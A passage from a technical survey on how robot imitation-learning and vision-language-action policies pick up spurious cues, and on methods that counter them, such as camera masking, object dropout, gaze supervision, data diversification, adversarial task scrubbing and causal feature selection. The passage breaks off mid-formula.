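A robot may need its wrist camera to grasp an object but not to carry it to the right place. *AC-VLA* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to correct a failure on new combinations of familiar tasks. Suppose the demonstrations always show a banana going onto a plate and a pack of chewing gum going into a tray. If the policy is then instructed to put the banana into the tray, it may still go to the plate, because the wrist camera shows a close-up of the banana while the gripper holds it, and in training that view always meant the banana was going to the plate.

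During training, the method prevents the policy from using the wrist image while the gripper is closed and the robot is placing the object. The policy then has to find the target from the instruction and the camera that shows the whole scene. It can still use the wrist image for approaching and grasping. After training, the policy runs as usual with both cameras.

Besides using this mask, Peng and colleagues split each demonstration into steps such as "pick" and "place" and train on both the steps and the full task. They tested the mask and the splitting separately with π0.5 on LIBERO. The last two columns show success rates on two sets of new combinations.

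| Training | Familiar tasks | New spatial tasks | New goal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full demonstrations | 97.4% | 35.5% | 46.6% |
| Full demonstrations and mask | 96.5% | 47.3% | 67.0% |
| Full and split demonstrations | 96.6% | 51.6% | 67.5% |
| Full and split demonstrations and mask | 96.7% | 64.2% | 73.3% |

The mask alone improved the results by about 12 and 20 points and lowered results on familiar tasks by less than one point. On a real robot, the full method raised success on new combinations from 35.0 to 82.5 percent, while success on familiar tasks fell from 93.7 to 88.7 percent. This experiment did not test the mask separately.

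Removing the wrist camera altogether would have hurt performance far more, since success without it was only 0.1 to 2.9 percent on the four groups of familiar LIBERO tasks. Peng and colleagues present this drop as evidence of a shortcut, but removing a necessary input would produce the same result. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, hiding only the objects from the wrist camera also reduced success to between 0 and 2.7 percent. The gain from the mask is better evidence of a shortcut, because the policy does better on new combinations when it cannot rely on this view during placing.

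A robot may still need the close-up when its gripper is closed. A robot inserting a plug into a socket holds the plug throughout the most delicate part of the task, so the same rule could hide the view it needs. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) object more broadly, in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, that discarding an input permanently removes information other tasks may need. They prefer to keep the input and change the training.

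The harmful camera also differed between the two robot studies. It was the overhead camera for Zhao and colleagues and the wrist camera for Peng and colleagues, because different things changed after training. Moving the table or the pen holder alters the overhead image but barely changes the wrist camera's close-up of the pen. Changing an object's destination also leaves the close-up intact, but makes it misleading. An engineer therefore has to know which shift to expect before deciding which camera to distrust.

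Another option is to use an external camera in place of a wrist camera. *FoveaVLA* (Chen, Zha and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to predict where the robot will next touch something and to request a high-resolution crop of that region from an external camera. On four sets of real-world tasks, the policy succeeded in 70.8 percent of trials with one external view and 77.1 percent in the FoveaVLA-Dual version, compared with 52.1 percent for π0.5 with a wrist camera. The advantage came from scenes with distractors or distant objects. When the target was in the wrist camera's view, π0.5 did equally well.

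### Dropping whole objects at random

The misleading cue is often one object in an image that also shows everything the policy needs. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the score display in the video game Pong. A policy cloned from ordinary frames did poorly when the score was covered, but a policy cloned from frames with the score covered played well whether or not the score was visible.

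Covering the score requires knowing that it is the problem. Their method, OREO, instead hides different objects at random during training:

1. Train an autoencoder that represents each frame as a grid of feature vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook of 512 entries.
2. For each training frame, flip a coin for every entry in the codebook.
3. Wherever an entry loses its coin flip, set the policy's features to zero at every grid position that uses it.
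4. Train the policy to predict the expert's action from the remaining features.

After training, the policy receives the whole frame. The codebook roughly substitutes for a list of objects, because regions that look alike tend to share an entry. In Pong, the paddles had the same or similar codes.

Standard dropout also hides features at random, but it hides each one independently. Suppose a digit covers four grid positions, and the policy can read it from any of them. If each position is hidden with probability one half, the policy can still read the digit in 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94 percent, of training frames. If the four positions share a code and are hidden together, the digit disappears in half of the frames, and the policy has to predict the action from something else. Hiding a random square has a similar weakness to dropout, since it may cover only part of an object or miss a second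 copy elsewhere.

The researchers compared these methods on 27 Atari games with the expert's previous action printed on each frame, as in de Haan and colleagues' experiments. The table shows scores scaled so that random play is 0 percent and a human player is 100 percent.

| Method | What it hides | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | Nothing | 73.2% | 44.1% |
| Dropout | Single features | 79.0% | 47.4% |
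| Cutout | A square of the image | 69.5% | 42.0% |
| DropBlock | Blocks of neighboring features | 91.7% | 49.8% |
| OREO | All regions that share a code | 105.6% | 51.2% |

OREO was the best method in 15 of the 27 games. Its lead over DropBlock was large on average but small for the median game, so a few games account for much of the difference. In a driving simulator, OREO completed 70 percent of routes with one turn, compared with 59 percent for dropout and 43 percent for plain cloning. On the hardest task, which had full routes and moving obstacles, OREO completed 30 percent of routes, compared with 26 percent for dropout.

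OREO hides causes as well as nuisances, so in Pong it is as likely to hide the ball as the printed digit. This encourages the policy to use many objects but does not make it invariant, because the policy can still give the nuisance some weight when the whole frame is visible. Hiding causes may also hurt performance, and OREO scored lower than plain cloning in Asterix and Breakout. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not identify causes, and they consider identifying them from images an open problem.

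### Using the expert's gaze

People who demonstrate a task also show what matters by where they look. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of people playing Atari games and driving in a simulator, then used the recordings to train policies that don't need an eye tracker after training.

For each frame, the method builds a mask with high values where the person looked. A person may remember something seen a moment ago or look ahead to something that is about to matter, so the mask also includes nearby frames:

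mask(i) = Σ over j from −k to k of α^|j| · N(gaze at frame i + j, spread γ/β^|j|)

Here N is a bell-shaped spot centered on the gaze point, and α and β are below 1, so spots from more distant frames are fainter and wider. A steady gaze adds up over several frames, while quick eye movements add little to the mask. The researchers then rescale the mask to values between 0 and 1.

The policy's image encoder also produces a map of where its features are most active. GABRIL averages the absolute activity over all feature types, turns the result into a distribution over positions and enlarges it to the size of the image. The training objective is

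loss = cloning loss + λ × average of (activity map − gaze mask)²

This encourages the encoder to respond to the places where the person looked, although it does not delete anything from the image.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues base the theory behind GABRIL on the assumption that changing a nuisance variable does not change where the expert looks, though they acknowledge that distractions can draw an expert's eyes. Under this assumption, they prove that nuisances do not affect a policy whose features can be calculated from the gaze mask alone. But such features would be inadequate for driving, because a driver may look at a traffic light in the same way whether it is red or green, and the mask would not reveal its color. The actual encoder has to retain more than the mask, and the proof does not cover this case.

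The table shows the average improvement over plain cloning in 15 Atari games. GMD is an earlier method that uses gaze to decide which features to drop, and it also needs gaze data when the policy is in use.

| Method | Ordinary frames | Frames with the previous action |
|---|---|---|
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GMD | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| OREO and GABRIL | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| GMD and GABRIL | 22.7% | 32.7% |

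On ordinary frames, OREO and GABRIL improved the score equally, and together they did considerably better than either alone. When the frames included the previous action as a digit, adding OREO to GABRIL helped only slightly. This second test suits the gaze assumption well because the researchers added the digit to the training images, so the players apparently never saw it and it could not have distracted them.

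In the driving simulator, GABRIL improved on plain cloning's driving score by 8.2 percent on familiar routes and 8.5 percent on new ones. The score combines measures such as route completion and collisions. The 76 percent figure for driving in the paper's abstract compares GABRIL's gain with the gains of other methods. OREO was too slow to train for the driving comparison.

Collecting gaze data takes extra work, but GABRIL does not need it for every demonstration. In two Atari games, it still performed reasonably well with only 20 percent of the gaze data. The method does not address the copycat problem, in which the policy relies on past actions.

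### What engineers must know in advance

These methods replace the search for an invariant set with prior knowledge, and each of them can fail when that knowledge is wrong.

| Method | What it requires | A case where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Removing proprioception | Cameras that show everything the task needs | The robot's arm is out of view |
| AC-VLA | The phase in which the wrist camera misleads | Inserting a plug that the gripper already holds |
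| OREO | Codes that separate nuisances from causes | A brake light and a red traffic light share a code |
| GABRIL | Experts whose gaze ignores nuisances | A driver often checks the speedometer |

OREO requires the least knowledge about the task. But if the brake light and the traffic light share a code, OREO always masks them together, so the policy never trains with only one of them masked. GABRIL has trouble with the speedometer because speed is useful to a driver but is also a source of the inertia problem. Gaze data shows that the driver used the reading, but not how a cloned policy might rely on it wrongly.

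A network can also learn how much weight to give each camera. Guo and colleagues included such a weighting in the residual head that corrects a large robot policy. Without it, the success rate fell from 95.0 to 90.0 percent and the overlap with the target from 80.4 to 64.8 percent. With this weighting, no one has to decide which camera is harmful. However, it is trained on the same recordings as the rest of the head, so it could favor a camera whose shortcut was reliable there.

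## Breaking spurious correlations through training data and adversarial training

Engineers can also keep every input and train the model not to rely on the misleading cue. They can change the training data so that the cue is unreliable, or add a training objective that penalizes reliance on it.

### A coin that is always in the same place

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right end, so moving right and getting the coin always earned the same reward. When they moved the coin, the agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

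Such an agent still hits many coins by accident. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. A success rate of almost 60 percent is therefore weak evidence that an agent is looking for the coin.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of them greatly improved the agent's behavior, and higher percentages helped more. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins only in the rightmost 20 percent of each level still learned to find coins anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in mazes. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near one corner of a maze, it kept heading for the corner unless the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

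In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured what share of training levels must separate the intended goal from the misleading one for ordinary training to succeed. Two of their three maze games required about 10 percent, while 1 percent was enough in the third.

Their explanation is that rare levels have little effect on average reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals call for different behavior in a fraction α of levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal then loses at most α on average. If training stops once average reward is within ε of the best possible, and α is at most ε, it may stop at such a policy.

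Abdel Sadek and colleagues let an adversary choose training levels where the agent's regret, or shortfall from the best policy, is high. In a game where the cheese is usually in the corner, an agent that always runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so it gets more practice on those levels. This worked when only 1 percent of the original levels distinguished reaching the cheese from reaching the corner.

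The adversary has to find or create such levels and estimate regret correctly. In one game, an adversary that estimated the best possible reward as the highest reward seen so far did worse than ordinary training. The agent rarely earned a high reward on the informative levels by chance, so the adversary underestimated the agent's regret there.

### Diversity and fragmentation in robot data

Large robot datasets combine recordings that many groups made separately. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes, and tested three policies trained on the collection. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three kept picking up a Coke can instead, a task that occurs only in a different sub-dataset.

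To measure how varied the data are, Xing and colleagues turn the first image of each episode into a feature vector. The similarity of two vectors u and v is exp(−t‖u − v‖²), which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. The number t sets how quickly it falls. They then define two quantities:

- diversity = 1 / average similarity of two images from the same sub-dataset
- disparity = 1 / average similarity of two images from different sub-datasets

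A collection is fragmented if its sub-datasets have low diversity and high disparity, so that each forms an isolated cluster. The ratio of disparity to diversity measures this fragmentation. The robot sub-datasets were far less diverse than common image datasets, and only 165 of their 182,158 tasks occurred in more than one sub-dataset.

Fragmentation can create a spurious correlation even if every group collects its own data carefully. Suppose two sub-datasets of equal size have no tasks or camera viewpoints in common, and task and viewpoint are independent within each one. Xing and colleagues measure the correlation in the combined data by normalized mutual information, which is 0 if task and viewpoint are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Here it equals

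4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the entropies of task and viewpoint in the two sub-datasets. Entropy measures unpredictability in bits. If each sub-dataset contains one task filmed from one viewpoint, C is 0 and the correlation is 1. If each contains four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the correlation falls to 1/3. The viewpoint still reveals the sub-dataset, but no longer the exact task.

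### Which kind of variety helps

Xing and colleagues tested this on LIBERO tasks in which a robot puts a bowl on a plate. The tasks differed in where the bowl started and in the matching instruction. During training, one group of tasks appeared only from one range of camera angles, and the other group only from a second range. They swapped the ranges for testing. People watched each trial and gave it a shortcut score of 1 if the robot attempted the task associated with the viewpoint, 0 if it followed the instruction, and 0.5 if its behavior was unclear.

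The researchers tested π0, a smaller vision-language-action model called MiniVLA, and Diffusion Policy, which receives no instructions. When the camera ranges were narrow and far apart, all three relied completely on the viewpoint and never succeeded in the swapped test. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced this reliance and eventually led to some successes. The reliance weakened before the successes appeared, so a policy can stop following the wrong cue and still fail at the task. Adding bowl positions with matching instructions also reduced reliance on the viewpoint in π0 and MiniVLA, but not in Diffusion Policy.

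In another experiment, more variety made the problem worse. The researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, and MiniVLA's success rate in the swapped test dropped to zero. If ten equally common tasks are split evenly between two viewpoints, the viewpoint narrows the task down to five possibilities, and the normalized mutual information between viewpoint and task is about 0.46. With one viewpoint per task, the viewpoint identifies the task exactly, and the normalized mutual information is 1.

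Extra data therefore helps if it varies the cue independently of the task. Xing and colleagues trained π0 on real-robot demonstrations of two instructions, each recorded by a different camera. They then added demonstrations with a third object, recorded by both cameras. In a separate test, they left the demonstrations unchanged and used an image-generation model to show each scene from the other camera's position.

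| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two instructions, one camera each | 0.60 | 20% |
| With a third object seen by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object worked even though the first two instructions still appeared from only one camera each. If the third object made up half of the demonstrations from each camera, the normalized mutual information between viewpoint and task would fall from 1 to 0.4. The viewpoint would no longer identify the task, so the policy would need the instruction. The tests had only ten trials per condition, and the researchers did not try generated images on the full Open X-Embodiment collection.

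The amount of overlap matters too. Xing and colleagues give a bound under which the correlation vanishes once every task and viewpoint occurs in both sub-datasets, but this is true only if the tasks, or the viewpoints, are equally common in both. Suppose task A and the left camera each account for 90 percent of one sub-dataset and 10 percent of the other, and are independent within each. Both sub-datasets then contain every task and viewpoint, but 82 percent of the left camera's recordings still show task A.

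### Why policies neglect the instruction

The same arithmetic explains why a robot policy may ignore what people tell it to do. *APT* (2026) considers data in which the image v almost determines the instruction ℓ. The instruction can then reduce uncertainty about the action a only slightly:

H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Here H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. With two tasks, if the image predicts the right one 99 percent of the time, this is about 0.08 bits. The best policy that ignores the instruction therefore has a training loss at most 0.08 bits higher than the best policy that uses it. *APT* argues that training tends toward the policy that ignores the instruction because it is simpler.

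Xing and colleagues suggest another reason. In a linear model whose weights start at zero, the first update to a feature's weight is proportional to the feature's covariance with the action. Doubling the distance between two groups of viewpoints roughly doubles this covariance, so the model learns to use viewpoint sooner. In Open X-Embodiment, images from different sub-datasets are further apart than their instructions are.

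Recent models still have this weakness. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) recombined positions such as "top" and "bottom" with colors such as red and blue to create new pairs of instruction and scene. The models responded to the instructions, but their accuracy varied sharply between combinations. Sometimes they grasped the object in a prominent position regardless of the color named in the instruction.

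### Task scrubbing

When new demonstrations are too expensive, engineers can change the training objective. Gerigk and colleagues developed a method called task scrubbing, which makes it harder for a policy to infer the task from the image.

The researchers use crossed cases to measure how often the robot follows a spurious cue instead of the instruction. In training, task A always appears with cue A, and task B with cue B. In the test, the robot receives the instruction for task A with cue B, or the reverse. The shortcut rate is the percentage of crossed trials in which the robot attempts the task paired with that cue in training. The researchers report the success rate separately because a robot can also fail without taking the shortcut, for example by dropping the right object.

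Task scrubbing builds on *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* by Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), who wanted features that do not reveal which dataset an image came from. During training, Gerigk and colleagues attach a small classifier to the visual features before they reach the language model. The classifier tries to identify the task from these features alone. The full training loss is

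L = L_action + w · L_task

where L_action is the error in predicting the expert's actions, L_task is the classifier's error, and w is a weight. A gradient-reversal layer sits between the visual features and the classifier. It passes the features on unchanged, but multiplies the training signal that comes back by a negative number. With −1 as that number, the updates follow these directions:

- classifier: reduce L_task
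- visual network: reduce L_action − w · L_task

The visual network is thus trained against the classifier, as the encoder was in Wen and colleagues' method for copycat policies. According to Gerigk and colleagues, the visual cue then becomes unstable for the policy, which comes to rely instead on the instruction because it stays the same throughout training. After training, engineers can discard the classifier.

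The first experiment used two LIBERO tasks with very different camera viewpoints. The table shows percentages before and after scrubbing, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. SmolVLA is a small vision-language-action model. SmolVLA-VLM keeps its pretrained vision-language model but has an untrained action network, and SmolVLA-V1 uses an older vision-language model.

| Policy | Success in crossed cases | Shortcut rate | Success in ordinary cases |
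|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 4 → 64 | 45 → 0 | 37 → 66 |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 4 → 64 | 17 → 0 | 34 → 66 |
| MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 |
| π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

Scrubbing eliminated the shortcut for π0 with almost no loss in ordinary performance. It was less reliable for π0.5, where the shortcut rate stayed at about 90 percent for one of the three seeds and average success in ordinary cases fell by 21 points.

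In a second simulator, the cue was a brown or white background, and the robot had to place a block on the left or right. Scrubbing raised π0's success in crossed cases from 0 to 62 percent but lowered its success in ordinary cases from 94 to 85 percent. Ordinary success fell further for π0.5, from 97 to 57 percent, and for SmolVLA-VLM, from 95 to 50 percent. Gerigk and colleagues suspect that the background was a stronger cue than the viewpoint. The classifier's target may also contribute. The classifier is trained to predict the task rather than the cue, so scrubbing works against any visual feature that differs between the tasks, including useful ones.

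The researchers also trained a real robot to place a cup on the left or right. In training, a purple cup always went left and a green cup went right. In a harder version, the purple cup also appeared with a blue towel in the background.

| Cue | Policy | Success in crossed cases | Shortcut rate | Success in ordinary cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup color | SmolVLA | 77.5 → 95.0 | 0 → 2.5 | 95.0 → 95.0 |
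| Cup color | SmolVLA-V1 | 57.5 → 87.5 | 17.5 → 0 | 95.0 → 90.0 |
| Color and background | SmolVLA | 47.5 → 92.5 | 27.5 → 0 | 100.0 → 97.5 |
| Color and background | SmolVLA-V1 | 0 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 0 | 100.0 → 97.5 |

These are the best results for scrubbing, but they come from one seed per condition and do not include π0 or π0.5. All the experiments also used only two tasks at a time, whereas a general-purpose robot has many tasks, several of which may share a cue.

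### Why some models are more susceptible

The policies in the first table trained on the same demonstrations, but their shortcut rates before scrubbing ranged from 0 to 100 percent. To test whether the backbone, the pretrained vision-language model inside each policy, explained the difference, Gerigk and colleagues put different backbones into the SmolVLA design. PaliGemma, which π0 also uses, made the policy most susceptible to shortcuts. Qwen2.5-VL had the best average score on general benchmarks, but the policy built on it also had a high shortcut rate and low success.

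Prior training on robot actions also matters. In the background experiment, SmolVLA-VLM took the shortcut in every crossed trial, while SmolVLA never did. The two have the same backbone, so SmolVLA's pretrained action network must account for the difference.

Other comparisons also found that a backbone's size and general ability are poor guides to robot performance, though they measured ordinary task success rather than reliance on shortcuts. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained policies with nine backbones on the same robot data. General benchmark scores correlated with robot performance in one simulated environment but not in the other two. On the SimplerEnv tasks, the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, succeeded in 60.4 percent of trials, and the largest, with 31.1 billion, in 44.8 percent. Larger backbones were not consistently better in real-robot tests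 for *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) either.

To see how a shortcut develops inside a policy, Gerigk and colleagues compare its internal state h in a crossed case with two reference states. One is the average state for the instructed task with its usual cue, and the other is the average state for the task that normally goes with the cue now in view. The action margin is

(distance from h to the task's state − distance from h to the cue's state) / distance between the two states

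The action margin is −1 if h matches the instructed task and +1 if h matches the cue's task. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, it had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the shortcut rate. Engineers can calculate it without running the robot by pairing existing training images with the other task's instruction.

The researchers then blocked the action network's access to images, language or other inputs, one layer at a time. Images pushed the internal state toward the cue in early layers. In SmolVLA, language pushed it back toward the instructed task in later layers. This correction was weak or reversed in the models prone to shortcuts.

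In a separate test, Gerigk and colleagues penalized the action network for attending to images. This worked fairly well for SmolVLA and SmolVLA-V1, but π0 and π0.5 still had shortcut rates of 68 and 79 percent. The amount of attention an input receives does not determine how much it influences the action.

### Invariant behavior without an invariant representation

During scrubbing, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance or below. But when the researchers trained new classifiers on the finished policies' visual features, even simple linear ones could still identify the task. The policies had largely stopped acting on the cue, although it was still present in their features.

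An adversary's failure to recover information from a network's features is poor evidence that the information is gone. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to classify Twitter messages while hiding the writer's race. The adversary's accuracy in predicting race fell to 49.0 percent, where guessing would give 50, but a new classifier with the same architecture reached 56.0 percent on the finished features. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar result.

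This was a failure for Elazar and Goldberg because they wanted to remove the information. A robot policy only needs to choose the right action, and the scrubbing results show that it can do so while its features still contain the cue. Invariant behavior therefore does not require an invariant representation. But if engineers later fine-tuned the policy on data in which the cue was reliable again, it could go back to using the cue.

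Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, try to make the representation itself invariant. Their method, DILL, works in three steps:

1. Create altered versions of recorded clips by changing things like the viewpoint, background or image quality.
2. Train one encoder to give the same clip similar features in every version, and a second to capture what the alterations changed. A further objective discourages correlations between the two sets of features.
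3. Train the policy to predict the first encoder's features for the next few frames, and to use this prediction when choosing an action.

In Xing and colleagues' test with swapped viewpoints, the base model never succeeded and had a shortcut score of 0.73. DILL succeeded in 58 percent of trials and had a score of 0.05. Training on altered images alone was much less effective. On the visual changes in LIBERO-Plus, a policy with the same architecture and altered data but without DILL's objectives averaged 38.2 percent, compared with 69.1 percent for DILL.

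DILL had a higher average success rate than OpenVLA-OFT, another robot policy, because it did better with sensor noise and especially with moved cameras, where it succeeded in 68.4 percent of trials and OpenVLA-OFT in 10.4 percent. OpenVLA-OFT did better with new backgrounds, at 93.6 percent to DILL's 70.0, and slightly better with new lighting. Engineers using DILL also have to decide in advance which changes should not affect the action.

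### Choosing the strength of scrubbing

The right value of w for task scrubbing varies widely. In the LIBERO experiment it was 0.5 for π0 and 12 for MiniVLA. For SmolVLA-V1 it was 1 in LIBERO but 0.175 in the background experiment. Gerigk and colleagues chose these values by training one seed at different settings and looking for a low shortcut rate and high success in the crossed cases. The reported improvements therefore depend partly on information from the shifted test conditions, as in the original Colored MNIST experiment with invariant risk minimization.

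Engineers preparing a robot for an unknown shift would not have this information, and ordinary tests cannot provide it. In LIBERO, π0 succeeded in 70 percent of ordinary cases before scrubbing and 69 percent afterward, although its behavior in crossed cases had changed completely. The real-robot experiment is more encouraging because the researchers reused the LIBERO weights.

Gerigk and colleagues suggest adjusting the weight w based on the language share, which measures how strongly the instruction affects the policy's internal state compared with the visual cue. But the attention penalty raised this share above 90 percent in every model tested, including the two that kept taking the shortcut. The action margin may be a better guide, since it tracked the shortcut rate closely, but the researchers did not use it to choose w. They consider setting w from ordinary cases alone an open problem.

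If engineers know the cue well enough to stage crossed cases, they can record demonstrations of some of those cases and add them to the training data. Recording demonstrations takes more work than running tests, but Xing and colleagues' result with a third object shows that the new demonstrations need not cover every combination. Gerigk and colleagues compared scrubbing with ordinary training and the attention penalty, but not with adding a few of these demonstrations.

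## Whether causal features transfer better on real datasets

In most of the robot experiments, the researchers planted the shortcut or chose the shift that would expose it. Larger comparisons use data that nobody arranged for this purpose, but they test predictors instead of policies. A predictor estimates something about a person or an image, such as whether a patient has diabetes, but does not act on the estimate.

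Some of the findings carry over to choosing actions. If a clinic offers a blood test to everyone whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold, the predictor's inputs are also the policy's inputs, and the decision has the form of a contextual bandit. But in these studies a prediction does not change what the predictor sees next, so they cannot show the errors that arise when a cloned policy takes over from an expert. None of their features reflects the predictor's own earlier output, as the brake light did in the driving example. Most of the studies also measure accuracy, the share of correct answers, which can miss features that matter to a decision. If the clinic tests people whose risk is only 20 percent, a feature could change who should be tested without ever changing the most likely answer.

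### Early comparisons of training methods

Domain generalization means training a model on data from several environments, called domains, for use in a new one. The standard baseline is to pool the data. Nastl and Hardt recount that in 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared many specialized methods with pooling on image datasets and found that none, including invariant risk minimization (IRM), was systematically better.

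Their test suite, DomainBed, is still a standard comparison. One of its datasets, PACS, contains photos, artworks, cartoons and sketches, and the model must classify images in a style it has not trained on. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists an average accuracy of 83.8 percent for pooling and 81.1 percent for IRM. On sketches, pooling reached 77.1 percent and IRM 71.1 percent. In 2023, Gardner and colleagues released TableShift, a similar benchmark for tabular data about people, and again found no systematic advantage over standard training.

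These comparisons don't show whether the methods failed to find the stable causes or the stable causes don't help. Nastl and Hardt distinguished between these explanations by selecting causal features by hand.

### Sixteen tasks with hand-sorted features

They used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen came from TableShift. For each task, they consulted published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner, then sorted the features by their causal role:

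- **Causal:** the feature almost certainly influences the target, and influence in the other direction is hard to argue.
- **Arguably causal:** all the causal features, plus those that may both influence the target and respond to it, and those that plausibly influence it.
- **Anti-causal:** the target almost certainly influences the feature, and influence in the other direction is hard to argue.

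In the diabetes task, the model predicts whether a person has a diagnosis, and the domains are racial groups. The causal features are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity is only arguably causal, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin therapy can also cause weight gain. Diet, exercise, alcohol, current smoking and mental health are also only arguably causal, because a diagnosis gives people reasons to change their habits and can cause distress. The anti-causal features include high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and stroke, which diabetes makes more likely. They also include health insurance, since the cost of treatment encourages patients to get insured.

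The sizes of the groups differ greatly between tasks, as these six show:

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Poverty | 54 | 43 | 15 | 6 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 | – |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison, using tree ensembles such as XGBoost, several kinds of neural network, and methods designed for robustness or domain generalization. They tried 50 settings for each method and chose among them using only accuracy on held-out data from the training domains.

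### What the full feature set gained

In all 16 tasks, the full feature set had the best accuracy in both the training and the new domains, up to the margin of error. The arguably causal features did better than the causal ones in every task. In the diabetes task, the feature sets' accuracies in the new domains were within about one percentage point of one another, while in the income task they differed much more.

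When the domain changed, the full set lost significantly less accuracy than the causal set in seven tasks, as measured by the size of the shift gap (accuracy in the new domain minus accuracy in the training domain). The causal set had the smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where its model predicted the more common outcome for everyone, and a constant prediction can have a small shift gap without being useful.

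Causal models behaved almost like this in seven of the 16 tasks. That is unsurprising with five features out of 7,491, so the comparison partly measures how much information a model receives. The arguably causal set is a fairer test because it usually keeps most of the features. Its shift gap was statistically indistinguishable from that of the full set in 15 tasks, so dropping the other features added almost no robustness.

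Five tasks had anti-causal features. Alone, these features predicted no better than a constant answer in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domains. Yet adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in the new domains in all five tasks.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 12 percent of people have diabetes, high blood pressure triples the odds, and obesity quadruples them. If the two features are independent given the diagnosis, the probability of diabetes is 29 percent with high blood pressure alone, 35 percent with obesity alone, and 62 percent with both. Only both features together change the most likely answer from "no" to "yes", but either one alone could still help the clinic decide whom to test.

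### Causal methods and robustness checks

The specialized causal methods did not help either. Eight tasks had enough training domains to run them, and on those tasks IRM, risk extrapolation (REx, which penalizes differences in error between domains) and three related methods never improved on ordinary models with the arguably causal features. Their results typically lay between those of the two causal feature sets.

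Algorithms that infer causes from data often found none. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) found causes in one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it. The PC algorithm, which reconstructs a causal graph from tests of independence, found some in four of 14 tasks. For unemployment, it selected a person's occupation and the number of weeks worked in the past year, although the number of weeks worked is a result of unemployment. None of the feature sets these algorithms selected beat the arguably causal features.

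Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models to check whether errors in how they had sorted the features could explain the result. With one exception, removing a single causal feature did not produce a set that beat the full one, and adding single features to the arguably causal set gave similar or better results. They also tested 500 random subsets per task. Only a few significantly outperformed the full set, all in ASSISTments, where the model predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly. Those subsets all left out the skill being tested, such as rounding. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so their better performance does not favor causal selection.

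Nastl and Hardt's synthetic experiments, in which causal features performed better only after a strong shift, suggest one explanation. The minimax theorem covers the worst case over arbitrarily large interventions, and these domains may differ much less. Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theorem's assumptions are unlikely to hold in such data.

They offer another explanation for why predictors that use all features do well. They argue that if every domain is a positive reweighting of every other, the best classifier in one is the best in all. This holds if the weights depend only on the features. If the weights also depend on the target, the most likely outcome for people with the same features can differ between domains.

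### Whether the causal labels were right

Theory predicts that the mechanism that produces the target is stable, so it matters whether the selected features captured that mechanism. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the features did not. They chose three tasks where the full feature set had an especially large advantage, and used plots from Nastl and Hardt's appendix that show how much each feature's relation to the target changes between domains.

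In the income task, place of birth and race shifted strongly, although both were labeled causal. Age and difficulties with vision or memory also shifted strongly in a task about public health insurance. Many features not labeled causal barely shifted. Machlanski and colleagues infer that either the labels were wrong or hidden confounders had disturbed the relations.

They illustrate their view with a simulation:

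y = ax + s(b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + …) + noise

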